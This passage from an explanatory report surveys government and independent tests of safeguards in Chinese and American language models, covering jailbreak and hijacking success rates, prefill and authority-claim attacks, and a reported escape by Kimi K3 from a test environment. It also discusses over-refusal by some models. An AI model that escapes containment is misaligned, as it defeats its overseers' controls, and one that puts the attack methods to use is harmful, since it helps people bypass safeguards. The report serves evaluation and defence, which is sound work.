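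CAISI also found that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. An attacker who bypasses a well-defended model's safeguards may therefore be able to bypass those of several others with little extra effort. A tester who tries attacks collected from weakly defended models on a strong one will probably overestimate the strong model's robustness. CAISI's automated search avoids this problem by looking for weaknesses in each model separately.

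### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. The assessment covers only a few cyber tests, a limit the institutes attribute to the way the model was hosted. It mainly assesses the model's capabilities, but briefly reports that safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations during the tests.

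The institutes report no refusal rate, jailbreak test or hijacking test for Kimi K3. The model may well refuse openly malicious requests, as GLM-5.2 mostly did. The assessment also does not show that American models would have behaved differently, because the institutes switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities.

The lack of refusals matters more because Kimi K3 could do part of the work. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The institutes estimate that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

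Across all 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own assessment two weeks earlier had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark. Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome the benchmark measures, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They add that the simulation is easier than a real attack in some respects, because it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through the network that its designers built in. Ten attempts, one of which succeeded, are also too few to estimate the model's success rate reliably, but a person with a private copy can run it repeatedly. UK AISI has warned that the growing cyber abilities of open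 models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* in November 2026 that Kimi K3 also broke out of a UK AISI test environment, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Such an escape is a containment failure and doesn't show how the model responds to harmful requests. But operators who rely on isolation instead of refusals need to make sure the isolation works.

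### Why prompt-based results are a lower bound

CAISI left the refusal training in place in every model it tested for the GLM-5.2 assessment. It calls the results a lower bound on ease of misuse because an attacker can also alter the weights. An attacker who can either prompt the original model or alter its weights will get harmful help on at least as many tasks as one limited to prompts, even if altering the weights rarely works.

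Outsiders can't edit a hosted model's weights, so a prompt-based test comes closer to measuring everything an attacker can do. It still isn't complete, as UK AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 shows. Thirty public jailbreaks are a small part of all possible prompts, so CAISI's cyber results probably underestimate what an expert attacker could get from any model, open or closed.

GLM-5.2's better resistance to jailbreaks therefore helps mainly when people use the model as Z.ai published it. Customers will find it harder to misuse the model in a business's product, and casual users who copy a jailbreak from a website will fail more often. The resistance protects much less against someone willing to alter the weights. Two open-weight models with very different scores in CAISI's tests might comply with harmful requests almost equally often once their weights have been altered.

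"Lower bound" here refers to the attacker's choice of methods. It is not a statistical guarantee, because a grading error or a lucky jailbreak can push a measured rate above the true one. The bound also applies to how easily people can get an answer, not to how much harm they could do with it.

The argument only partly applies to hijacking. The attacker can't change the weights of the victim's copy, and the victim doesn't want to make the agent easier to hijack. But the attacker can download the same model and practise on it in private, whereas the provider of a hosted model may notice such attempts. CAISI's automated search imitates some of this practice, although a patient attacker could spend longer on it.

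### Criticism of the DeepSeek evaluation

Critics of the September 2025 evaluation have objected to its political origin. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to assess adversaries' AI for possible security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence". A blog post by Winsome Marketing argues that this wording presupposed the evaluation's conclusion. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the description of Chinese models as "adversary AI". In NIST's announcement, that phrase comes from the commerce secretary and from the list of CAISI's duties.

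The assignment explains why CAISI tested DeepSeek and looked for security problems, and it would also explain a one-sided choice of results to publicise. It can't easily explain a gap between 94% and 8% unless CAISI chose a jailbreak that it knew would work badly on American models, and there is no evidence of that. Even Winsome Marketing accepts that DeepSeek's models appear to have real weaknesses against jailbreaks and hijacking.

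CAISI's later publications also count against the idea that it reports only what suits the administration. It found that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) reported that the model cost less to use than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found DeepSeek more expensive. It also says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. These publications don't settle whether the 2025 evaluation was fair. Outsiders can't repeat the tests that used private requests, but they can download the same DeepSeek models and try their own.

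The four American models CAISI tested all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so their average may not represent American models in general. Three were closed models, which could have had filters around them that a downloaded DeepSeek model lacks. The fourth, gpt-oss, has open weights, which partly addresses this objection. If the 8% is a simple average of all four models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, still far below R1-0528's 94%. But NIST's announcement doesn't name the models behind the average, and it refers to "reference" models for jailbreaks and "frontier" models for hijacking, so the two groups may differ.

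The GLM-5.2 assessment is less helpful on this point. All the American models in its safeguard tests were closed and ran with their companies' filters on, so their scores combine the effects of training and filtering.

The cost comparison drew a similar complaint. CAISI compared DeepSeek V3.1 with a smaller American model so that performance would be similar, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that CAISI explained this choice and acknowledged its limits. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper model as GPT-5-mini. The jailbreak and hijacking results do not depend on this comparison.

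A further objection is that the evaluation mixes security with censorship. NIST presented both as risks to developers, consumers and national security, and reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Measuring this is legitimate, but a model can repeat propaganda and still refuse to write malware, or do the reverse. Readers who see the findings together under "shortcomings and risks" may wrongly conclude that CAISI caught DeepSeek's models spying or sabotaging.

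Hartford, who builds AI models including Dolphin, makes this complaint most directly in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He argues that NIST turned open science into a security scare, and points out that CAISI's evaluation contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. This is a fair correction to alarming headlines. The stolen login details in CAISI's tests were simulated, and the agents passed them on because an attacker had told them to.

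CAISI's security findings don't depend on DeepSeek having planned anything, because weak safeguards are a problem for users even if the developer is honest. CAISI also measured censorship separately from jailbreaks and hijacking, so the censorship results don't affect the 94% figure. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers capability, agent security and safeguards but has no section on censorship, which makes it easier to read for evidence about safeguards.

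### Models without a published safeguard test

CAISI's other evaluations of Chinese models did not test safeguards, though their titles can suggest they did. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for capability and censorship and examined its adoption. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. CAISI has safeguard results for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 because it compared them with GLM-5.2, but it gives them much less attention than GLM-5.2's results.

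Neither the US nor the UK government appears to have published a test of the safeguards in any Qwen model, although Qwen is the most downloaded of the Chinese families. CAISI has run Alibaba's QwQ on a cyber benchmark, which measured ability, and a version of Qwen3 appears in the censorship results for Kimi K2 Thinking. Neither test measured whether Qwen refuses harmful requests.

| Model | Government evaluation | Harmful requests | Agent hijacking |
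|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | CAISI, September 2025 | Tested with a common jailbreak | Tested |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | Not tested in this evaluation | Not tested in this evaluation |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Tested plainly and with the best of 30 jailbreaks in cyber; also tested in biology and on exploit tasks | Tested with public and newly developed attacks |
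| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | No separate test; safeguards did not stop cyber tasks | Not tested |
| Qwen family | No safeguard evaluation found | None found | None found |

Neither institute appears to have published a safeguard test of a newer Chinese open-weight model since the Kimi K3 assessment, which leaves some recent claims unchecked. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing them, and that Z.ai carried out security reviews before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. A government test could show whether the reductions worked and whether the models now refuse the exploit tasks their predecessors accepted.

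The governments may know more than they have published. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told US agencies to set up a classified process for testing AI models' advanced cyber abilities, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test*. The order concerns what models can do, so the tests may not cover whether they refuse harmful requests. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee also has a classified annex. In the public part, the committees warn that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

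## Tests by companies, non-profits and researchers

Security companies, non-profits and academics have tested many of the same Chinese models that the US and UK governments tested. In the newest tests, models from DeepSeek and Moonshot refused almost all plainly stated harmful requests, but complied with almost all of them when researchers added a simple attack. The quality of the evidence varies. Some testers publish success rates, others announce only that a jailbreak worked, and several sell products meant to prevent the failures they report.

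### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published one of the first safeguard tests of DeepSeek R1 on 31 January 2025. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each one. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero to make the results easier to reproduce. Software checked for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. The program found a jailbreak for all 50 requests, and the assessment cost less than $50. Cisco doesn't state how many attempts the program could make, or whether it used DeepSeek's service or a downloaded copy.

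The researchers used 50 harmful requests and counted a success whenever the program found a way to get one answered, so Fortune (2025) was misleading in describing the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts. The 100% success rate shows what a persistent attacker can achieve with software, but is weak evidence of how R1 responds to ordinary users. HarmBench covers copyright violations and harassment as well as chemical weapons, so many of the 50 answers may have been fairly harmless.

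Other models did badly too. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is also open-weight, had an attack success rate of 96%, according to Futurism. Capacity reported 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and SecurityWeek reported 26% for OpenAI's o1. Out of 50 requests, these rates equal 48, 18 and 13 successful attacks. R1 was the only model to fail every time, but it failed only two more requests than Llama, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between those two models and the other two is much too large to be due to chance.

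Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. These included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. But Cisco didn't test this explanation, and the comparison gives it little support. The reasoning model o1 did best, while Llama 3.1, which wasn't a reasoning model and came from a much richer company, did almost as badly as R1. A simpler possibility, raised by a reader under Cisco's post, is that DeepSeek put little effort into refusals.

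Cisco also had a commercial interest in the result. It used a method similar to the one in its AI Defense product, and its post recommends that businesses buy protection from third parties. Cisco's presentation of the result therefore deserves scrutiny, but the result itself has held up well. CAISI, which has no products to sell, later got similarly high rates from DeepSeek's models with a single common jailbreak.

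### DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

FAR.AI tested a much newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, through DeepSeek's own programming interface (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers then tried three attacks that require no expertise in machine learning.

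| Attack | What the attacker must control | Estimated time needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak written for DeepSeek V3.2 | The user's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| A false claim of special authority | The user's message and the system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| A beginning written for the model's answer | The user's message, the system prompt and the start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

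Every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time in every subject. The researchers used the public jailbreak unchanged from the version that had circulated on social media when V3.2 was current.

Struppek and colleagues give neither the number of requests nor the grading method. A success rate of 99.6% requires at least 223 attempts if it is a simple share, so the sample was probably several times larger than Cisco's. The missing grading method matters more, because a lenient grader might count vague answers as harmful, though the researchers describe the answers as highly detailed. They also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so these attacks seem to cause little of the loss in ability, or "jailbreak tax", that Nikolić and colleagues measured. This suggests the harmful answers could be competent, but it doesn't show that they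 would work.

A beginner may need more time than estimated, since the estimates come from people whose job is to break models' safeguards. Someone using a chat app normally controls only their own messages, which is enough for the public jailbreak. Through DeepSeek's developer API, the researchers could also write the system prompt and the start of the answer. DeepSeek could withdraw that option from its customers, but not from people who run the weights themselves.

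### What a perfect refusal rate leaves out

DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every dangerous request made directly, so it could evidently distinguish them from ordinary ones. It stopped refusing when the attacks changed the text around the requests.

The third attack, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, suggests why. A language model generates each word based on all the text before it, including any part of the answer already there. Refusal training makes a refusal the most likely way to begin answering a dangerous request, but after a cooperative beginning, the most likely continuation may be more cooperation. A tester who sends only plain requests never sees this, because the model then writes the whole answer itself.

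FAR.AI found the same pattern in a Moonshot model six months later. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they began each of its answers with the same short text, the highest compliance rate they measured was 99.4%. They found the weakness in every subject they tested, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

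Because one text worked for nearly every request, an attacker would only have to find it once. Cisco's program looked for a separate jailbreak for each request, so an attacker using that method would have to search again each time. The 15 minutes spent on DeepSeek's public jailbreak average nine seconds per request over a hundred requests, and other people can copy the text without repeating the search.

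Plain refusal tests are also becoming less useful for comparing models, because many models now get nearly perfect scores. Ubicloud, a cloud provider, compared a Claude model with Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Three of the four refused between 96% and 99% of HarmBench's requests and resisted all the ready-made jailbreaks from JailbreakBench. Kimi nearly matched Claude on the best-known benchmarks. Ubicloud points out that a buyer who looked only at those benchmarks would reasonably conclude that the leading open-weight models were about as safe as the closed one. But JailbreakBench dates from 2024, and a model that resists its ready-made jailbreaks may still fail against a newer attack that takes 15 minutes.

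### GLM-5.2 and tasks with no stated purpose

The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through the model's public service. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model accepted every offensive cyber task and every dual-use biology task (one with both legitimate and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that it could not finish the cyber benchmark. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in cyber and biology capabilities.

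CAISI also got no refusals on its exploit-development tasks, although it found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests. These results are consistent if GLM-5.2 responds mainly to what users say they intend, since a benchmark of technical ability usually sets a task without stating a criminal purpose. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) likewise reported that people could get past the model's refusals by making their requests sound harmless.

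The biology results are harder to reconcile, because GLM-5.2 declined some of CAISI's sensitive questions even though CAISI doesn't describe them as malicious. The most likely explanation is the choice of questions. "Dual-use biology" can include routine laboratory problems, and a model could reasonably answer all of those while refusing questions more closely related to weapons.

SaferAI tested the model through Z.ai's public service, while CAISI tested only the downloaded weights. If Z.ai had filters on its service, they stopped none of SaferAI's tasks. Open weights don't explain this result, because a provider can block any request sent through its own service.

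It is less clear whether GLM-5.2 should have refused, because defenders do much of the same work. Graphistry, which tests models on cybersecurity investigations, told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for work of nearly frontier quality. Claude's many refusals may have blocked dangerous work, legitimate work or both. To find out, SaferAI would have needed a comparable set of clearly legitimate tasks. The refusals also make it hard to compare the models' abilities, because a model may be able to do a task it refuses.

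### Mindgard and other tests of Kimi

Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, told the BBC in September 2026 that it had jailbroken Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm in July. According to Mint, the models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations and offered further ideas of their own. Mindgard didn't establish whether any of the information would work. The accounts of its test don't include a success rate, so it is unclear whether the attack was as reliable as FAR.AI's or took days of trial and error.

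Moonshot replied that it welcomed outside testing and was reviewing the findings. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, it also shared with the BBC part of an email telling Mindgard that its model generally had a high refusal rate for such requests in internal tests. This may well be true, but it doesn't rebut Mindgard's findings, because Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with almost none of FAR.AI's direct requests and still failed almost completely under attack.

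Mindgard also claimed that a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 could let hackers run code on the computing resources connected to the model and reach the internet from there. If those computers belong to Moonshot or to a business that uses Kimi, an outsider could launch attacks from them, and the owner could prevent this by limiting what the model can run. A criminal who runs Kimi on his own computer gains nothing from this access, since he can already run code there.

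SplxAI, another security company, tested the older Kimi K2 under three conditions. It gave the model a safety score of 4.5% with no system prompt, 65.1% with a basic one and 82.7% with a prompt strengthened by SplxAI's own product. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 39.7%, 99.2% and 98.8% under the same conditions. SplxAI has an interest in the third result, but most of Kimi's improvement came from the basic prompt, which raised its score by about 61 percentage points. The product added another 18. It did not improve Claude's safety score, although it improved Claude's separate security score.

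*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent study, could not isolate the effect of a provider's filter. It compared Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, with the published weights running without one on another company's servers. But the model reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service and not on the other, so any difference in refusals could come from the filter, the reasoning or both. Agarwal would have needed to test a third version, with reasoning but no filter, to separate the two effects.

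### Qwen and the work of Chinese evaluators

There is much less evidence on Qwen. Researchers often include small Qwen models in academic benchmarks because they need little computing power, but the stress tests by FAR.AI, SaferAI and Mindgard covered other model families. Qwen models also vary so much in size that a good result for Alibaba's largest hosted model would be weak evidence of how the small ones would perform.

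Chinese institutions also evaluate these models, but their main published work addresses somewhat different risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers dangers such as cyber offence and self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers. The February 2026 edition also examines how OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, interacts with other agents on the social network Moltbook, and tests ways to reduce the resulting risks. Much of this work concerns what an AI system can do, or might do without being asked. A model could therefore do well on these tests because it lacks a dangerous ability, even if it would try to help with harmful requests.

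The laboratory developed the underlying framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Green models are suitable for routine use, yellow ones need stronger protections and controlled deployment, and developers should suspend work on red ones until they have reduced the risk. The yellow zone is hard to apply to open-weight models, because developers give up control over deployment when they publish the weights.

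### Whether a fix can reach downloaded copies

The V3.2 jailbreak was public, and FAR.AI ran it through DeepSeek's own service, where a filter could have caught the text. DeepSeek could also have trained V4 Pro to resist the attack before publishing the weights. Either the company did neither or its attempts failed. Struppek and colleagues report no response from DeepSeek.

DeepSeek could publish corrected weights, but this would not change the copies people have already downloaded. A bank that runs the model for its staff might well install the new weights. If it had fine-tuned the old version, however, it would have to fine-tune and test the new one. People who publish compressed or adapted versions would also have to repeat their work and testing, and many have no reason to do so.

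People who run ordinary software with a security flaw usually want the fix, because they are the potential victims. Someone who jailbreaks his own copy of a model is the attacker and wants to keep the flaw. A corrected version can therefore protect users from agent hijacking, since they have every reason to install it, but it can't stop someone from jailbreaking the old version he already has. If he keeps the old version, he misses later improvements, so it becomes less attractive as newer models overtake it, unless he can jailbreak those too.

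Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can bring a fix to more users by replacing the weights or adding a filter for everyone they serve. Many people depend on these companies for the largest models. But the developer can't compel the companies to act, and a customer who dislikes the change can move to a company that hasn't made it.

Fixes are most dependable when developers make them before release. Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It planned to give selected security partners access during the delay. A delay helps only with flaws found before the weights are released. Mindgard emailed Moonshot about its jailbreak on 27 July 2026, the date by which Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's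 weights, and wrote again about a week later. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment. Even an immediate reply would probably have come too late to fix the first copies of K3 that people downloaded.

Security researchers usually tell a company about a flaw in private and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. Waiting does less good if no fix can reach the copies of a model already in circulation. FAR.AI's policy is to tell developers about flaws they can fix and to share unfixed or unfixable ones more widely, so that businesses and governments know about them. Publication can also help attackers, and Mindgard withheld essential details of its method when it published on 12 September. This makes the jailbreak harder to copy but prevents other researchers from checking how often it works.

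## Whether country, openness or developer explains the differences

People usually explain a weak safeguard score in one of three ways: the model is Chinese, its weights are open, or its developer put little effort into safeguards. The last explanation best fits the results of tests that put many developers' models through the same procedure. Several Chinese and open-weight models resisted jailbreaks well, and some closed American models did badly. But the testers didn't measure effort directly, such as by spending or staff, so the evidence for this explanation is largely that country and openness fit the results poorly.

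### Country

*Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a Cisco study by Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), compared eight open-weight models, each from a different developer. The researchers sent every model 1,024 single-message attacks. They then ran conversations, mostly of five to ten turns, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo played the attacker and changed its approach after each reply. The attacker pursued 96 forbidden aims, such as spreading misinformation or stealing data.

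| Model | Developer's country | Success rate, single message | Success rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | US | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | US | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| Phi-4 | US | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | France | 22.0% | 92.8% |

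In multi-turn conversations, the attacks succeeded 71% of the time on average against the three Chinese models and 52% against the four American ones. Country might explain some of this difference, but rates for the American models alone ranged from 26% to 87%. With single messages, the averages were almost the same, at 13% for the Chinese models and 11% for the American ones.

Gemma's result also makes the American average look better than it should. Without Gemma, the average in conversations rises to 60%. The version Cisco tested has only a billion parameters, and a model that small may appear to resist attacks because it can't follow a long conversation well enough to be useful to an attacker. On single messages, Gemma did worse than Qwen. Small differences in the table mean little, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, graded conversations it had taken part in.

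Tong and colleagues, who are based in Beijing, published jailbreak results for 18 models on general harmful requests, including crime, hate speech and privacy violations. They used five role-play jailbreaks from a public collection, with GPT-4o as the grader. Sorting their results by country and openness gives four groups:

| Group | Number of models | Median attack success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
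| Chinese, open-weight | 7 | 8.8% | 0.7% to 45.3% |
| Chinese, closed | 3 | 4.6% | 3.9% to 11.1% |
| American, open-weight | 2 | 17.4% | 4.3% to 30.5% |
| American, closed | 6 | 1.8% | 0.1% to 33.1% |

The average rate is 11% for all the Chinese models and 9% for all the American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, had a rate of 0.7%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed American model, had a rate of 33%.

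But public templates are weak attacks, and the low rates here don't hold for stronger ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 3.5% in this test and 73% in a later Cisco test with adaptive conversations. FAR.AI got a later Kimi model to answer almost every harmful request by starting its answers with the same short text. The results are good evidence that Chinese developers can train a model to resist well-known jailbreaks, but not that Kimi K2.5 is as hard to jailbreak as a Claude model.

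### Openness

In Tong and colleagues' test, the open-weight models did worse than the closed ones from the same country. But publishing the weights can't by itself change how a model answers a prompt, because the same weights with the same settings behave the same way on any computer. Openness matters in a prompt-based test only if the developer trains the model differently because it plans to publish it, or if the hosted models have filters that the downloaded ones lack. It matters much more when an attacker changes the weights.

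Being closed is not enough to make a model resistant to attack. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed American models for Cisco and found multi-turn attack success rates from 7.9% to 88.3%. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off had the highest rate, followed by Gemini 3 Pro. The five Claude models were between 11% and 16%. Cisco used different prompts and counted differently in its open-weight study, so the percentages shouldn't be ranked together, but the spread among closed models is at least as wide as among open-weight ones.

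FAR.AI's tests of closed models give the clearest contrast. Timm and colleagues counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject. They built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, and another 500 from combinations an experienced tester expected to work.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
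|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

All four models come from American companies that keep the weights private and can put filters around the model. Neither country nor openness can explain why two of them failed so often.

The best closed models are expensive to jailbreak, but not immune. The costs in the table assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and the $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, as no jailbreak is known to exist at that price. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which tend to work better against strong safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that his team, which has worked with most of the leading developers, has jailbroken every frontier model it tested, although dedicated engineering made the work much harder.

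### The developer and the release

The same developer can publish a resistant model and a vulnerable one. In Tong and colleagues' test, the attack success rate fell from 18% for Kimi K2 to 0.7% for Kimi K2.5, and from 33% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. It rose from 4% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 30% for Llama 4 Maverick. The rate was 9.6% for DeepSeek V3.2 but 45.3% for V3.2-Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning. Country and openness are the same within each pair, so something about the individual release must have made the difference.

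The direction of change can also depend on the kind of harm. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for things such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor, even though the Gemini family has improved against ordinary jailbreaks.

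F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, publishes an index in which a higher score means more resistance to common jailbreaks and injected instructions. In July 2026, the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 81, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 scored 74 and GLM-5.2 scored 47, while Claude Sonnet 5 led with 93. A smaller Qwen3.5 model, with 122 billion parameters, scored only 31, but it scored 90 on F5's separate index for attacks on agents.

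F5 sells AI security testing, and its scores are harder to interpret than plain success rates. They also seem somewhat inconsistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 resisted misuse better than the other Chinese models it tested, but the two organisations used different attacks and mostly different models, so both results could be right. F5's index is still useful evidence that being Chinese or belonging to the Qwen family doesn't predict a model's score.

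Chang and colleagues looked for signs of developers' priorities in their technical reports. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not discuss safety or security in theirs, and conversational attacks on their models succeeded 86% of the time on average. For the other five developers, the average was 51%. Whether a developer discussed these topics separates the models better than country does, but Llama is an exception. Meta discussed safety, yet attacks on Llama succeeded 87% of the time, perhaps because Meta expects the businesses that use its models to add their own protections. A company's report is also only a rough guide to how much safety work it did.

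In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI attributes the strength of the best closed models to over a year of steady investment in layered defences. It adds that developers have described these defences publicly and already use them in their products, so the companies with weaker models could have done the same. This explanation is plausible, but FAR.AI did not compare what the four companies spent. Without those figures, the argument risks being circular, because a weak score could be taken as proof of the low investment that is meant to explain it.

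Tong and colleagues also conclude that a developer's investment matters more than whether it publishes the weights. They point out that Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same overall violation rate, 10.5%. But that average includes results that have little to do with misuse, such as performance on very hard science questions. On harmful requests with a jailbreak, Qwen's rate was 4.7% and Claude's was 0.3%. The conclusion may well be right, but this example is weak evidence for it.

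### What a like-for-like comparison needs

The most quoted comparisons set self-hosted Chinese models against hosted American ones. If C is the attack success rate for a Chinese model without filters, and A is the rate for an American model with its filters on or off, then

C − A(on) = [C − A(off)] + [A(off) − A(on)]

C − A(off) is the difference between the models, and A(off) − A(on) is the effect of the American company's filters. Suppose that C is 90%, A(off) is 40% and A(on) is 10%. The gap between C and A(on) is 80 percentage points, of which 50 come from the models and 30 from the filters. If A(off) were 85% instead, the gap would still be 80 points, but only 5 would come from the models. A tester who measures only C and A(on) can't distinguish these cases.

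Outside testers usually can't switch off a company's filters to measure A(off), but governments sometimes can. When the UK and US institutes compared the cyber abilities of American models with Kimi K3's, they had the American models' system-level safeguards switched off. They could presumably measure refusals the same way.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the nearest comparator for the Chinese models because its weights are public and testers can run it without filters. In Cisco's open-weight study, GLM-4.5-Air's attack success rate in conversations was only nine percentage points higher than gpt-oss-20b's, while DeepSeek V3.1's was 40 points higher and Qwen3-32B's was 47 points higher. The study covered 499 conversations across all the models, or about 62 per model if divided evenly. With so few, the nine-point gap could easily be chance, but the two larger gaps are unlikely to be. DeepSeek and Qwen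 are therefore still weaker when compared without filters, while GLM's disadvantage largely disappears.

Even gpt-oss is an imperfect comparison. It is much smaller than the leading Chinese models, and its resistance may come partly from refusing too much. *aiXamine* (2026), a test suite, scores models on over-refusal, and higher scores seem to mean fewer needless refusals. The larger gpt-oss model scored 72, compared with 88 for GPT-5 and 92 for DeepSeek-R1. Most of the gap with DeepSeek-R1 comes from one of the four sets of requests, on which gpt-oss scored 15 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.

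A fair test would hold at least the following conditions equal:

| Condition | What the tester should do | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Let the attacker control the same parts of the conversation for every model | A model looks weak because only its interface lets the attacker write the start of the answer |
| Layers | Test every model without filters, then every model behind the same filter | The score mixes the model's training with the provider's filters |
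| Capability | Compare models that do about equally well on harmless tasks | A model looks safe because it is too weak to help |
| Settings | Use similar reasoning effort and system prompts | A provider's default setting raises or lowers the score |
| Attack effort | Spend the same amount of work looking for new attacks on each model | Attacks developed on one model make the others look stronger |
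| Language | Put the same requests in English, Chinese and other languages, and check the grader in each | A model looks weak because its refusal training was mostly in another language |

Cisco's open-weight study comes close to a like-for-like comparison on layers but not on capability, since it compared a one-billion-parameter model with others many times larger. Chang and colleagues themselves recommend testing different sizes from the same family, as well as other languages. Testing a Chinese company's model in English could affect the results a good deal, in either direction, but the size of the effect is unclear. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) assessed Chinese and American models together in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, partly because fragmented testing had made it hard to tell whether safety was keeping up with ability.

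### Possible causes of weak refusals

The best-supported cause is reasoning training, in which developers train a model further on worked solutions in mathematics, science and programming to make it better at hard problems. This changes some of the weights that refusal training had adjusted. If the new examples contain no refusals, the model can partly lose its tendency to refuse, even if the examples are harmless. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which reasoning models were less safe than the models they came from when developers had added no safety examples.

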